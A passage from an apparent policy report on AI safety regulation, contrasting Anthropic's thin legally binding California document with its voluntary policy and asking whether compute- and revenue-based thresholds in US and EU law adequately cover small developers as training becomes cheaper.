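That document shows how a company can separate its voluntary promises from its legal ones. Anthropic published it in December 2025, shortly before the California law took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards. Anthropic says it keeps legal duties in separate documents so that its main policy can focus on the worst risks. California can therefore fine the company up to $1 million for violating the thinner document, while the more detailed promises remain voluntary.

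The American laws leave out almost every small developer, including most firms that build on others' models. Like the EU's value-chain cap, they spare smaller firms paperwork, but they measure size by revenue and computation instead of number of employees. Anthropic also recommends in its policy that smaller developers be spared unnecessary compliance work.

### Whether small developers pose less risk

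The amount of computation used to train a model is a reasonable first indicator of how dangerous it is. The largest models have generally had the most advanced abilities, and new risks are likely to appear in them first. A start-up that trains a small model to sort invoices has little need for a plan to prevent the model from helping people make bioweapons, and a requirement to hire a safety team might force it to abandon the product.

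Training compute becomes a less reliable guide to risk as training gets more efficient. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to achieve today, and the requirement falls by two thirds each year. It would be about 7 × 10^25 after one year, below the American threshold, and about 7 × 10^24 after three years, below the European one too. The ability would be as dangerous as before, but many more developers could afford to develop it, and none of them would automatically have to publish a framework.

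DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reportedly trained its R1 model for only $6 million, though the research behind it seems to have cost much more. DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul pledge nor published a framework when Stelling and colleagues did their study. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier and stricter bill partly because it covered only large models. He warned that smaller, specialised ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". The law he signed a year later also covers only large models. A draft would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers began to pose a catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped that clause.

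Small developers usually reach a given capability after the leading laboratories do. The delay helps if governments and companies use it to study the capability and prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the next model could exploit. But a large developer's safeguards don't carry over to a small developer's model, and if the small developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them once somebody finds a problem.

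The precautions a model needs therefore depend more on what it can do, and whether its developer can still withdraw it, than on the developer's revenue. A small company could start with a short set of standard tests and stop there if its model was clearly less capable than others already in use. If the tests found a dangerous ability, a company of any size would need outside help before releasing the model. The EU's power to designate smaller models comes closest to this approach, but it works only if the AI Office learns about a dangerous model in time, and a small developer that hasn't run any tests can't warn the office.
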